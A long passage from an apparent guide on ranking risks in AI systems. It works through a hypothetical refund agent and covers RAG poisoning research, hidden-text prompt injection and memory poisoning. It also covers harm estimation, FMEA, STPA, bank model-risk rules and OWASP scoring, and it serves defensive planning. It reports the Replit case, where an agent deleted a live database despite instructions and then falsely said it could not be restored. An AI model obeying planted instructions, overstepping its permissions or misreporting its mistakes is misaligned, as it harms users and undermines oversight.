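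In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how much an attacker could do by adding documents to the store, without being able to read it or query the model. For each target question they chose a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" when asked who is the CEO of OpenAI. They built each planted text from two parts, one that resembled the question so that the search would fetch the text, and one that led the model to give the wrong answer after reading it.

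On one dataset, researchers added five malicious texts per target question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, even though this version of the attack used no knowledge of the search software. The store's size gave little protection because the model reads only the few texts that best match the question.

That result probably depends heavily on planting five texts. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts the system fetches. A fact that appears in many documents should therefore be harder to displace than one that appears in a single policy page. Companies often try to keep one official version of each policy, which is good for consistency but leaves few correct texts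 to outnumber false ones.

Later systems also process documents more than Zou and colleagues' basic set-up did. Many cut documents into chunks, then use a second model, a reranker, to choose the chunks that best answer the question. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects planted documents in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. They divided the similarity between the question and the best chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document. A ratio near 1 means that chunking barely weakened the attack. In their tests, rerankers reliably chose chunks with a ratio of about 0.70 or higher.

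With small chunks, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, and all 100 planted documents fell below the 0.70 threshold. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack in which every chunk makes sense by itself and contains the false answer. Its median was 0.81, and only 7% of documents fell below the threshold. But besides editing rights, their attacker needs either an open model similar to the victim's reranker or a way to see the reranker's scores.

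These figures measure how well a document survives processing, not how often the final answer is wrong. The comparison may also understate how well the older attack works, because Zou and colleagues report that a few planted texts with hundreds of tokens in total are enough, and texts that short might fit into a single chunk. Counting chunking and reranking as security controls would be unwise, since an attacker who expects them can tailor texts to them.

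Success rates from different papers are a poor guide to how likely an attack is to succeed at a particular company. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) re-ran several attacks with one planted document per question, a store of 361,000 texts and GPT-4 as the judge of the answers, and it warns that its results can't replace the original papers' headline figures. The models attacked in these experiments, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also old. Still, the experiments give a team good reason to assume that anyone who can edit a document has some power over every decision that relies on it.

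Someone with that permission can plant false facts, hidden instructions or triggers, or add so many irrelevant passages that the right one drops out of the results. *RAGuard* (2026), a proposed defence against false facts, explicitly excludes the other three. A company that buys a defence against "poisoning" should check which of these attacks it covers.

After a wrong answer, an investigator needs to know whether the model made it up or took it from a document. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends two logs for this. One records every addition, change and deletion in the document store, with the time, the writer and a hash, a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does. The other records which chunks were included in the model's input for each request. With both, the investigator can trace an answer to a document and then to the person or program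 that wrote it. A change made directly in the index won't appear in the ingestion software's log, so the database needs a log too.

### Instructions hidden in content

Indirect prompt injection arrives by the same routes as a false fact but contains instructions for the model. For example, someone might email the refund agent about a broken kettle and add, in white text on a white background below the complaint, that a supervisor has approved a €480 refund and that the agent should pay it without opening the order record.

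The mail software passes all the email's text to the model, including the part a clerk wouldn't see. The email reaches the model through the same channel as the developer's instructions, so nothing reliably marks it as text that is only to be read. If the model follows the hidden text, its output names the payment tool and the amount, €480. The payment software receives a valid request from an authorised agent and sends the money.

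Zou and colleagues argue that hidden instructions work less well than false facts in a document store, because the search has to fetch the instructions first and because detectors can often spot them. The first reason doesn't apply when an agent reads every email in an inbox. As for detection, the OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to assume that some injections will get past training and filters, and to limit what the agent can do.

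Hidden instructions can also make a system leak data, but only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to sensitive data, and there is a way to send that data out. A chat window that displays links may be enough to send it, since a web address can carry the stolen text.

An injection saved in an agent's memory can affect outputs long after the email that brought it. Suppose the shop lets its agent keep notes between tasks, and a customer writes that orders from her company are exempt from the €500 limit. If the agent saves this as a fact about refunds, it may apply the exemption next month in a conversation where nobody mentions it. In practice, everyone whose text the agent summarises can write to its memory, even though an access list would name the agent as the only writer.

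Outsiders can also change an output through tool results. In 2023, World of Warcraft players faked excitement on Reddit about "Glorbo", a character who didn't exist, and a website's article-writing model reported on it. The players needed no access to the website because the model took its material from a forum where anyone could post. Sensor inputs can be just as open to outsiders. nccdavid mentions stickers on road signs that caused the vision systems of self-driving vehicles to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

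User input normally affects only the user's own conversation. It can affect other conversations when a system saves it or shows it to somebody else's model, for example when a model summarises a forum thread for every visitor. The team should then also list it as a document, a memory or training data.

### Biba's rule

An output usually has several sources, and some are more trustworthy than others. Kenneth Biba, a researcher at MITRE, proposed a way to handle this in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He assigned an integrity level to all programs and data. In his strict version, a program may read only data at its own level or higher and write only to data at its own level or lower, so less trustworthy data cannot affect more trustworthy programs or data.

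The strict version doesn't suit a refund agent, which would be forbidden to read customers' emails. Biba's low-water-mark version lets a program read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

new level = min(old level, level of the data).

A result is no more trustworthy than the least trusted input that shaped it. The shop might assign trust level 3 to the return policy, which only the finance team can edit; level 2 to order records, which the shop's own software creates; and level 1 to customers' messages, which can contain anything.

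The agent starts at level 3 and stays there after reading the policy. It falls to level 2 when it opens the order record, and to level 1 when it reads the customer's message. If the shop requires level 2 for a payment, the agent can no longer make one. This holds even if the policy is excellent, because the message could have changed how the agent applied it.

The shop could let the agent read the message only to find the order number. A separate program that never sees the message would then work out the refund from the policy and the order record, which puts the payment at level min(3, 2) = 2. But the order number also came from the customer, so on a strict reading the payment is still at level 1. On that reading, the rule would forbid all refunds, since every refund begins with a customer's request.

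The usual solution is a deliberate exception, which security researchers call endorsement. A short program checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the warehouse has received the goods and that nobody has already refunded them. If so, the order number rises to level 2. Engineers can read and test such a program far more easily than they can predict how a model will respond to every possible email. Modern information-flow defences automate much of this work.

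The agent also has to start afresh for each customer, because otherwise one message would keep it at level 1 all day. Any note it saves after reading a message, and every later decision that uses the note, also belongs at level 1.

Biba's rule would put a language model trained on the open web at level 1, along with everything it produces. In practice, teams treat the model as trustworthy enough for the job and rely on tests to justify this. That is reasonable, but tests can miss a problem, as they did with the poisoned medical models, so the team should write the assumption down.

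### Ordinary errors travel the same routes

The levels describe who can change data, not whether the data is correct. A ten-year-old return policy stays at level 3 as long as only the finance team can edit it. Stale, mislabelled or missing data affects the output through the same routes as an attack.

Stale data is perhaps the most common case. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and deletes the old page, but its chunk stays in the index. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, deleting a document doesn't automatically remove its chunks, embeddings or stored answers. If ten customers a day ask for refunds between day 15 and day 30, and the agent finds the old rule half the time, the shop makes five wrong payments a day, or 150 a month.

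TechSpot notes that even PubMed, a curated index of medical research, includes papers on treatments and tests that better evidence has since replaced. A model trained on these papers could recommend an outdated treatment even if every author wrote in good faith.

Labels go wrong when, for instance, a hurried clerk marks every claim without a photograph as fraud and the shop trains its model on her decisions. Missing data is harder to notice because there is no wrong document to find. If the indexing software can't read scanned pages, and the exception for faulty goods exists only as a scan, the agent will refuse customers with faulty goods because of a general policy that is itself correct.

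An attacker usually picks a profitable target and tries to look ordinary, whereas an error may affect many kinds of cases. This can make errors easier to find in a random sample, but they may also last longer because nobody is looking for a culprit. Passwords and permissions do little to prevent stale pages or careless labels. Expiry dates, a count of documents before and after indexing, and a second labeller for a sample of cases can catch errors and some attacks. For each source, the team should also record when somebody last checked that it was current and complete.

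### Putting the sources in order

A team can't examine every data source equally closely, so it needs to compare them. The main factors are how many important decisions one change could affect, how many people could make that change, how much effort it would take, and how soon someone would notice.

Reach and visibility combine naturally. The number of decisions that one change affects is roughly

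decisions per day that use the source × days until someone corrects it.

The refund agent makes 200 payments a day. With invented figures for the rest, three of its sources compare as follows.

| Source | Who can write to it | Days until correction | Payments affected by one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Any customer | Not applicable | 1 |
| Return policy | Six employees | 5, because staff consult it too | 1,000 |
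| Memory shared between customers | Any customer, through the agent | 30, because nobody reads the notes | 6,000 |

Shared memory ranks first without the need for weights or scores. It is as easy to write to as a message but affects far more payments. It is also easier to write to than the policy, and problems in it take longer to appear. The shop might well decide it doesn't need shared memory.

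The message and the policy are harder to compare. One message affects only one payment, but a fraudster can send a hundred. A change to the policy affects many payments, but it requires an employee's account or mistake. The ranking depends on how often each is likely to happen and how much the wrong payments would cost. A single setting could also change the ranking. If the shop began to index customers' reviews alongside its policy, any customer could write text that the agent might retrieve as policy.

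## How much harm does a wrong output do while the system stays up?

Once a team knows which decisions the system makes and who can change the data behind them, it needs to estimate how much harm a wrong output would do. A rough estimate is enough because the team only needs to rank the decisions, and the harm often differs between them by far more than the error in the estimate.

### Building the estimate

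The team can start with the number of wrong decisions that take effect before anyone finds out:

wrong decisions before discovery = decisions per day × share wrong × days until discovery.

In the earlier example of the outdated return policy, 2.5% of the refund agent's 200 daily payments were wrong, which is five a day, or 150 in 30 days.

The next step brings in the size of the harm and whether anyone can reverse it:

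lasting harm = wrong decisions × harm per decision × share that cannot be undone.

If the average wrong payment is €80, the 150 payments come to €12,000. If the shop gets 40% of the money back, the lasting harm is €7,200. Staff time spent writing to 150 customers is a separate cost.

The agent also refuses 60 claims a day. Suppose 5% of these refusals, or three a day, are wrong, and nobody notices for 120 days because most of the customers give up. That makes 360 wrong refusals worth €28,800. The shop can pay most of the customers once it finds out, but if it can't reach a quarter of them, the lasting harm is again €7,200. Unlike the agent's payments, which appear in the shop's accounts as a loss, the refusals look like a saving.

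The team should therefore count harm to everyone affected. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) separates effects on the information system from effects on people and society, and traces how one leads to the other. It covers attacks and misuse, so a team that uses it has to add ordinary errors. Some harm can't sensibly be converted into euros. A hospital might count injuries from wrong doses separately and rank dosing decisions first.

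An average is a reasonable estimate of the harm from ordinary errors, but an attacker will choose the most profitable cases. Five fraudulent refunds a day at the agent's €500 limit cost €2,500, compared with €400 for five average errors. Separate estimates for errors and attacks are therefore useful.

The delay is usually the least certain factor. A team can estimate the share of wrong outputs from a sample, perhaps to within a factor of two or three, but an error might last anywhere from an hour to two years, a range of more than 10,000 to one.

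### Delay makes harm harder to undo

The share that cannot be undone is rarely fixed, because it tends to grow with the delay. Suppose the payment provider lets the shop recall a refund for 14 days. If there are k wrong payments a day and the shop finds the error after t days, where t is more than 14, the number it can no longer recall is

k × (t − 14).

If a system makes five wrong payments a day, discovering the problem after 15 days leaves five payments that can't be recalled. Discovering it after 30 days leaves 80, so doubling the delay multiplies the lasting harm by 16.

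The end of the recall period is the deadline for the shop's checks. If 2.5% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 72% chance of containing at least one wrong payment, and a sample of 120 has a 95% chance. Checking 120 payments every week would probably reveal the error in time, if the checker can recognise a wrong payment.

The system also keeps producing wrong outputs after someone discovers the error, until somebody stops it. If a clerk reports the problem on Friday and nobody corrects the index until Tuesday, the calculation should include those four days.

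### When an outage is worse

Users usually notice an outage at once and a wrong output late or never, but an outage can still do more harm. The harm formula helps to compare the two. An outage of length T affects every decision during that time, while an error affects only a share w of decisions, but for a longer time t. If a missing decision does as much harm as a wrong one, the two are equally bad when

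T = w × t.

A two-hour outage is then as bad as a 1% error that lasts 200 hours, a little over eight days. For the shop, the error becomes worse much sooner, because a late refund does much less harm than a wrong one.

For an ambulance service, an outage can easily do more harm than wrong outputs. If dispatch software handles 100 calls an hour and gives 1% of them too low a priority, the error affects 24 calls before a supervisor notices it a day later. If the software stops for two hours and the dispatchers have no manual procedure, 200 callers have to wait. Availability controls should rank high wherever people need an answer at once and have no other way to get it.

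An unsafe fallback, such as payments that continue after a fraud check has stopped working, belongs with the wrong outputs in the decision list.

### Four cases

In all four cases below, the system kept running while it did harm, but only one case involved AI and only one involved an attacker.

| Case | AI? | Attacker? | Duration | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | No, fixed rules | No | About 22 months | About 34,000 wrong fraud findings made by computer alone |
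| Knight Capital, 2012 | No, trading software | No | 45 minutes | More than $460 million |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | No, malware in industrial controllers | Yes | Months or longer | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges |
| Replit, 2025 | Yes, a programming agent | No | One working session | A deleted company database, later restored |

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to find fraud among benefit claimants. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system could flag a discrepancy, send the claimant a questionnaire, decide that there was fraud, send a notice and begin collecting money, all without human involvement. Collection included intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. Claimants who didn't return the questionnaire were found to have committed fraud, according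 to the summary of the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The district court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it ran on logic trees, which are branching sets of fixed rules.

The agency stopped making these decisions automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed them. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that it had reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. Over about 680 days, that works out as

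59 findings a day × 0.85 × 680 days ≈ 34,000 wrong findings.

Many accounts give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the state found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that review. The later figure is better because it covers all the computer's findings that nobody had appealed.

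Even the 85% figure can be misread. In most of the reversed cases, including those that investigators had handled, claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so "overpaid" would often have been a correct output instead of "fraud". A team that measures an error rate has to specify which output it is judging.

Investigators had worked on another 22,589 cases, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The investigators' judgement may explain the lower rate, but the agency hadn't assigned cases at random, so investigators may have received clearer ones. When the agency was halfway through these cases, it gave reasons for the reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of them, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which made it look as if the person had worked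 in weeks when they claimed benefits. An investigator who followed the same rule would have made the same mistake as the computer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

The agency planned to refund more than $20.8 million, or about $470 for each of roughly 44,000 reversed findings, but refunds are a poor measure of the harm. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt and still fail credit checks. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 plaintiffs. That is about $6,700 each before any legal costs, or 14 times the average refund, though the plaintiffs were probably hit harder than most.

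**Knight Capital.** On 1 August 2012, this US trading firm's order router sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), traced this to two mistakes. In 2005, Knight moved a piece of code and broke an unused function it had left in place. In late July 2012, it installed new code incorrectly, so some orders triggered the old function, which couldn't detect when an order had been filled.

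Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million. That is about $10 million per minute of delay, although the loss also depended on what happened when Knight got rid of the shares. A weekly sample would be useless at this speed. Only an automatic check could have limited the loss, and the SEC noted that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

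Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The delay in the formula should therefore end when somebody understands and acts on a signal, which may be long after a computer produces it.

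**Stuxnet**, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes how one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. Another version changed the centrifuges' speed. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that the attack might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but nobody outside the plant could count them directly.

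Stuxnet compromised the machines, so ordinary security controls were relevant. But the plant kept running, and the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. An attacker who can change both the process and the readings can deliberately delay detection. To catch this, operators need a measurement that the attacker can't change, such as one from a separate pressure gauge.

In July 2025 a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. Lemkin's public posts are the main account of the incident, but Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

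Lemkin found out quickly, so the harm depended almost entirely on whether he could restore the data. The agent's second wrong output was telling him that he couldn't; the restore worked when he tried it. A team should base its estimate of the irreversible share of the harm on a tested restore, never on the system's own description of its mistake.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

These cases are easy to analyse afterwards, but ranking controls requires estimating harm before anything has gone wrong. Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for this since the US military wrote a procedure for it in 1949. A team lists the ways each component or function can fail, then records the causes, effects and existing checks for each failure.

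It then usually gives three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss the failure before it does harm. A detection rating of 10 means the checks will almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

For the refund amount that the shop's agent produces, with invented ratings, part of the analysis might look like this.

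| Failure | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount too low | The index lacks the exception for faulty goods | 5 | 5 | 9 | 225 |
| Amount too high | The old return policy is still in the index | 4 | 7 | 8 | 224 |
| Amount too high | A customer's email contains hidden instructions | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |
| No amount | The document store is down | 3 | 6 | 1 | 18 |

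The outage is more frequent than the hidden instructions, but it ranks last because everybody notices it. The ratings correspond roughly to the harm formula, with occurrence for the number of wrong decisions, severity for the harm and its permanence, and detection for the delay. They are much cruder, though, since a one-day delay might get a 3 and a one-year delay a 9. The difference between 225 and 224 is meaningless. In 2019, a US and German handbook for carmakers replaced the product of the three ratings with a table that gives severity more weight.

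Occurrence is also hard to rate for an attack. A worn part fails at a fairly steady rate, but a customer who finds that hidden instructions work can use them again the next day and tell other people. For some teams, it would be sensible to rate an attack by how easy it is to carry out.

FMEA is good at making people check every part of a system, including those they think are harmless. When the SEC announced Knight's penalty, one of its enforcement chiefs said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Knight's unused function would have been an obvious entry in such an analysis if someone had remembered it was still there.

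### STPA

A system can also do harm when no component has failed. The refund agent may correctly apply a rule to a correct order record and still pay before the parcel arrives. Analysts can look for such cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. In the shop, the agent is the controller, the payment is its command, and the order and warehouse records are its feedback. In the third step, the team asks how each command could be unsafe, and in the fourth, it asks why the controller might give an unsafe command.

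There are four kinds of unsafe control action. For a refund of €120 they might be:

- Not giving the command: the agent doesn't pay a customer who has returned a faulty kettle.
- Giving it when it causes harm: the agent pays a customer who has returned nothing.
- Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order: the agent pays before the warehouse has checked the parcel.
- Stopping too soon or continuing too long: the shop has agreed to credit €20 a month for six months, and the agent stops after four months or goes on for nine.

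The last kind applies only to actions that continue over time, so a single payment can't go wrong in this way. Knight's router went wrong in this way when it kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled, although each order was valid by itself.

The fourth step often leads back to the data sources. Suppose the warehouse's scanner marks a parcel as received when someone scans the label, before anyone opens the box. If the box is empty, the agent still pays €120 for it, even though the scanner, the record and the agent all worked as designed. The team can require that the agent not pay until a person has recorded what was in the parcel. Stuxnet fits the same step, because the operators had the right commands available but received false feedback.

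STPA provides no probabilities or scores, so it can't produce a ranking by itself. It helps find wrong outputs that a list of broken parts would miss, and the team can then estimate their harm with the formula. Doing both analyses for every output would take too long, so it makes sense to start with decisions that are frequent, costly or hard to reverse.

### How banks treat model risk

Banks have faced a similar problem with the statistical models that price loans and estimate losses. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defined model risk as the possibility of harm from decisions that rest on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports". Such harm can occur without an attacker or a breakdown, and even a correct output can cause it if somebody uses it for the wrong purpose.

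The Federal Reserve said model risk arises mainly because a model may contain fundamental errors and produce inaccurate outputs, or because people may use it incorrectly or misunderstand its limits. It added that the risk grows with the model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs, the extent of its use and its potential impact. Banks had to keep an inventory of their models and generally review each one at least once a year.

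The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and two other US bank regulators issued the same text. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. The definition no longer includes the words "incorrect or misused", but the regulators still warn that an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misapplies it.

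The revised guidance bases a model's importance, or materiality, on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and one possible measure is the size of the loan portfolio. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier because of their purpose.

Banks commonly use such judgements to sort models into tiers. A model that sets interest rates for $40 billion of mortgages might be in the top tier, with independent testing before use and frequent checks afterwards. A forecast of calls to a branch could be in the bottom tier, where the regulators consider it enough to identify the model, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it important. A small model might move up a tier because it calculates a figure for regulators.

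The regulators also ask banks to consider models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. This is useful for AI systems too. If five low-tier systems read one customer database, a single wrong field can affect them all, and the database may need better protection than any one of them would justify alone.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators intended to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

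The new definition of a model also excludes fixed-rule software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It would probably exclude software like MiDAS and a faulty order router like Knight's. A team that borrows the banks' tiers should therefore apply them to decisions, whatever kind of software makes them.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

A team could also look at what has gone wrong elsewhere. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which harm arises. She then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

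- Harm by design: the developer built the system to do harm.
- Misuse: a user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's intentions.
- Attacks on AI systems: an attacker changes what the system does.
- AI failures: the system makes an error, breaks down or produces biased output.
- Failures of human oversight: a person should have caught the problem and didn't.
- Integration harm: the system works as intended but does harm where it is used.

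AI failure played a part in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. One incident can involve several mechanisms, and in 48 cases the available information didn't show whether somebody had misused a system or built it to do harm. Most of the recorded attacks on AI systems were harmless experiments by researchers.

In two of Hoffmann's examples, errors took a long time to detect. In one, an algorithm in Arkansas set the number of hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong results for more than 19% of these people. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

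The other example is an English test for immigrants to Britain. The testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for others, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before a result was invalidated, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas. The reviewers saw one recording at a time, but a count of the flagged tests would have suggested that something was wrong with the software.

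The harm formula doesn't account for integration harm. Chicago's police used a gunshot detection system that led to about 70 dispatches a day, and an evaluation found that officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. Callers would still have waited longer if every alert had been correct and the share of wrong outputs had been zero. A team has to look for this harm separately, for example by asking what staff will stop doing once the system gives them new work.

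The database can't show how common any of this is. It relies on journalists, who tend to report striking events and controversial subjects. Hoffmann also points out that one entry may cover a single injury or a series of related events, and that some harms never appear as separate incidents. The database also doesn't record how many systems were in use or how many decisions they made, so 89 out of 200 can't be turned into a failure rate.

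Wrong outputs that nobody notices can't get into the database. Without the Arkansas lawsuit, the cuts in care might have looked like ordinary budget decisions. The incidents with the longest detection delays are therefore the most likely to be missing, so a lack of reports about similar systems is weak evidence that a team's own system does little harm. The team has to estimate the share of wrong outputs in the harm formula from its own samples. The incident reports are more useful for identifying failures to look for.

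## How do published methods turn the answers into a ranking?

Published methods turn a team's answers to the three ranking questions into an order of work by producing a score, a priority category or a list of permissions to remove. Most of the methods' designers had attackers in mind, so a team that also worries about ordinary errors has to adapt them.

### Borrowing a general ranking

The quickest approach is to adopt an existing list. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied entirely on a vote among practitioners. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the vote now carries 75% of the weight, and data from 6,639 real incidents carries the other 25%.

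Voters ranked misinformation, which covers incorrect, incomplete and misleading output, near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. It climbed two places in the ranking. Prompt injection stayed first even though the data contains few cases of it. OWASP attributes the small number of cases to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach the databases. That may be right, but there would also be few cases if voters overestimated the risk.

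The choice of weights matters a lot when votes and incidents give different rankings. Suppose a risk ranks ninth by votes and second by incidents. Its weighted average position is 7.25 if incidents count for a quarter and 5.5 if they count for half.

A general list also can't reflect one company's answers. The shop's newsletter tool and its refund agent would get the same ten risks in the same order, although a wrong refund costs far more than a poor summary. The list is more useful for checking whether a team has overlooked a risk.

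### Should impact come before likelihood?

Many teams rank risks by rating likelihood and impact and multiplying the two. Microsoft argues that this doesn't work for very large systems, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. People can review rare, severe failures one by one, but frequent failures need automatic controls.

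The arithmetic holds for a large enough system. If N is the number of interactions a day and p is the chance that a given interaction goes wrong, the expected number of failures a day is N × p. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service with two billion interactions a day would have about 2,000 failures a day. The refund agent, which makes about 275 decisions a day, would have about one every ten years.

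If each failure costs €1,000, the expected harm is €2 million a day for the large service and about 28 cents for the shop. This calculation is also a multiplication, so the problem lies in how a team rates likelihood. If it rates the chance per interaction on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems get a 1 and, for the same failure, the same product. Rating the expected number of failures per year across the whole system avoids this.

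A better reason to start with impact is that teams can rarely measure small probabilities. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 1,000 such tests that is 0.3%, or nearly one failure a day at the shop. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Random tests also reveal little about attacks, because an attacker who finds the one input in a million that works can send it every day.

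Impact alone is less helpful when a team has several severe risks, and Microsoft's text has no rule for ordering them. As an example with invented figures, suppose the shop counts any loss above €50,000 as severe and finds two such risks.

| Risk | Harm if it happens | Expected times a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder with an employee's password rewrites the return policy | €100,000 | 0.02 | €2,000 |
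| Fraudsters share an email that makes the agent pay | €60,000 | 0.5 | €30,000 |

The stolen password ranks first by impact, and the email ranks first by expected harm. A reasonable compromise is to use impact to decide which risks must have a response, then order those risks by expected harm.

The order of the controls can differ again, because controls have different costs. Suppose a second sign-in step for employees costs €500 a year and prevents 90% of the first risk, which saves €1,800, or €3.60 per euro spent. A program that checks every payment against the order record might cost €20,000 a year and prevent 80% of the second risk, which saves €24,000, or €1.20 per euro spent. Both are worth having, but the shop should probably start with the sign-in step, even though it addresses the smaller risk.

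Microsoft also recommends clear "never do" boundaries, which remove a few actions from the ranking. The shop might forbid the agent to send a refund to any account except the one that paid for the order.

Its advice on data sources distinguishes less between systems, because every boundary where external data can influence prompts, memory or actions counts as high-risk by default. That would put the newsletter tool and the refund agent in the same group until somebody considers the impact. In Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter page for engineers, teams use both impact and likelihood to inform the response plan, and impact doesn't take priority.

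### Questions that select threats

The OWASP AI Exchange uses a threat modelling process that works like a decision tree. A team first answers a series of questions to identify which threats apply, and each threat leads to possible controls. The Exchange's introduction for security professionals explains the consequences of three of these answers: who supplies the model, which data can change its behaviour, and what its outputs can trigger.

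Who supplies the model determines who can put a control in place. If the shop uses a hosted model, the supplier runs the model and its servers, while the shop is responsible for its own application, prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. If the shop downloads a model and runs it, it also has to check the file for tampering, isolate the model and install updates. If it trains or adapts a model, it is also responsible for the training data and the evaluation. One product may combine all three arrangements, so the answer can differ between components.

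Next, the team asks which untrusted data or instructions can change the model's behaviour. The refund agent and the newsletter tool both read text from strangers, so both are exposed to prompt injection. They differ in what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges. Only the refund agent can trigger a payment, so the guidance on agents applies only to it.

These questions closely match the first two ranking questions, but they select threats without ordering them. In an older edition of the guide, OWASP makes estimating likelihood and impact a separate step after identifying the risks. A team that stops after identifying the risks has a shorter list of controls but doesn't know which to implement first.

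The method is also about security, which the OWASP AI Exchange defines as preventing unauthorised acts, including manipulation of a model's behaviour. Ordinary errors, such as the outdated return policy, fall outside that definition, so the team needs another way to add them to its list.

### A score for agents

OWASP also has a numerical scoring method, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The project released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) from 0 to 10. SC Magazine's *CVSS 4.0 keys-in on threat intelligence metrics and OT, ICS and IoT* describes CVSS as the standard for measuring a vulnerability's technical severity.

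To get a CVSS score, an assessor records details such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, how complex the attack is and what kind of account the attacker needs. The assessor also rates the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in other systems it can reach. A calculator turns these ratings into a base score.

OWASP assumes that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can plan, use tools and remember. The assessor therefore rates the agent on ten factors, scoring each 0, 1, or 0.5 for anything in between.

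| Factor | Gets 0 if | Gets 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | The agent commits actions in production or critical systems by itself |
| Tools | It has read-only tools or no external access | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud accounts |
| Language | Only structured inputs drive it | Ordinary language directly drives its planning and tool use |
| Context | It uses no signals from its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
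| Non-determinism | It follows fixed rules | Its behaviour varies widely and the safeguards are weak |
| Opacity | Logs fully explain each action | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It keeps long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination with other agents |
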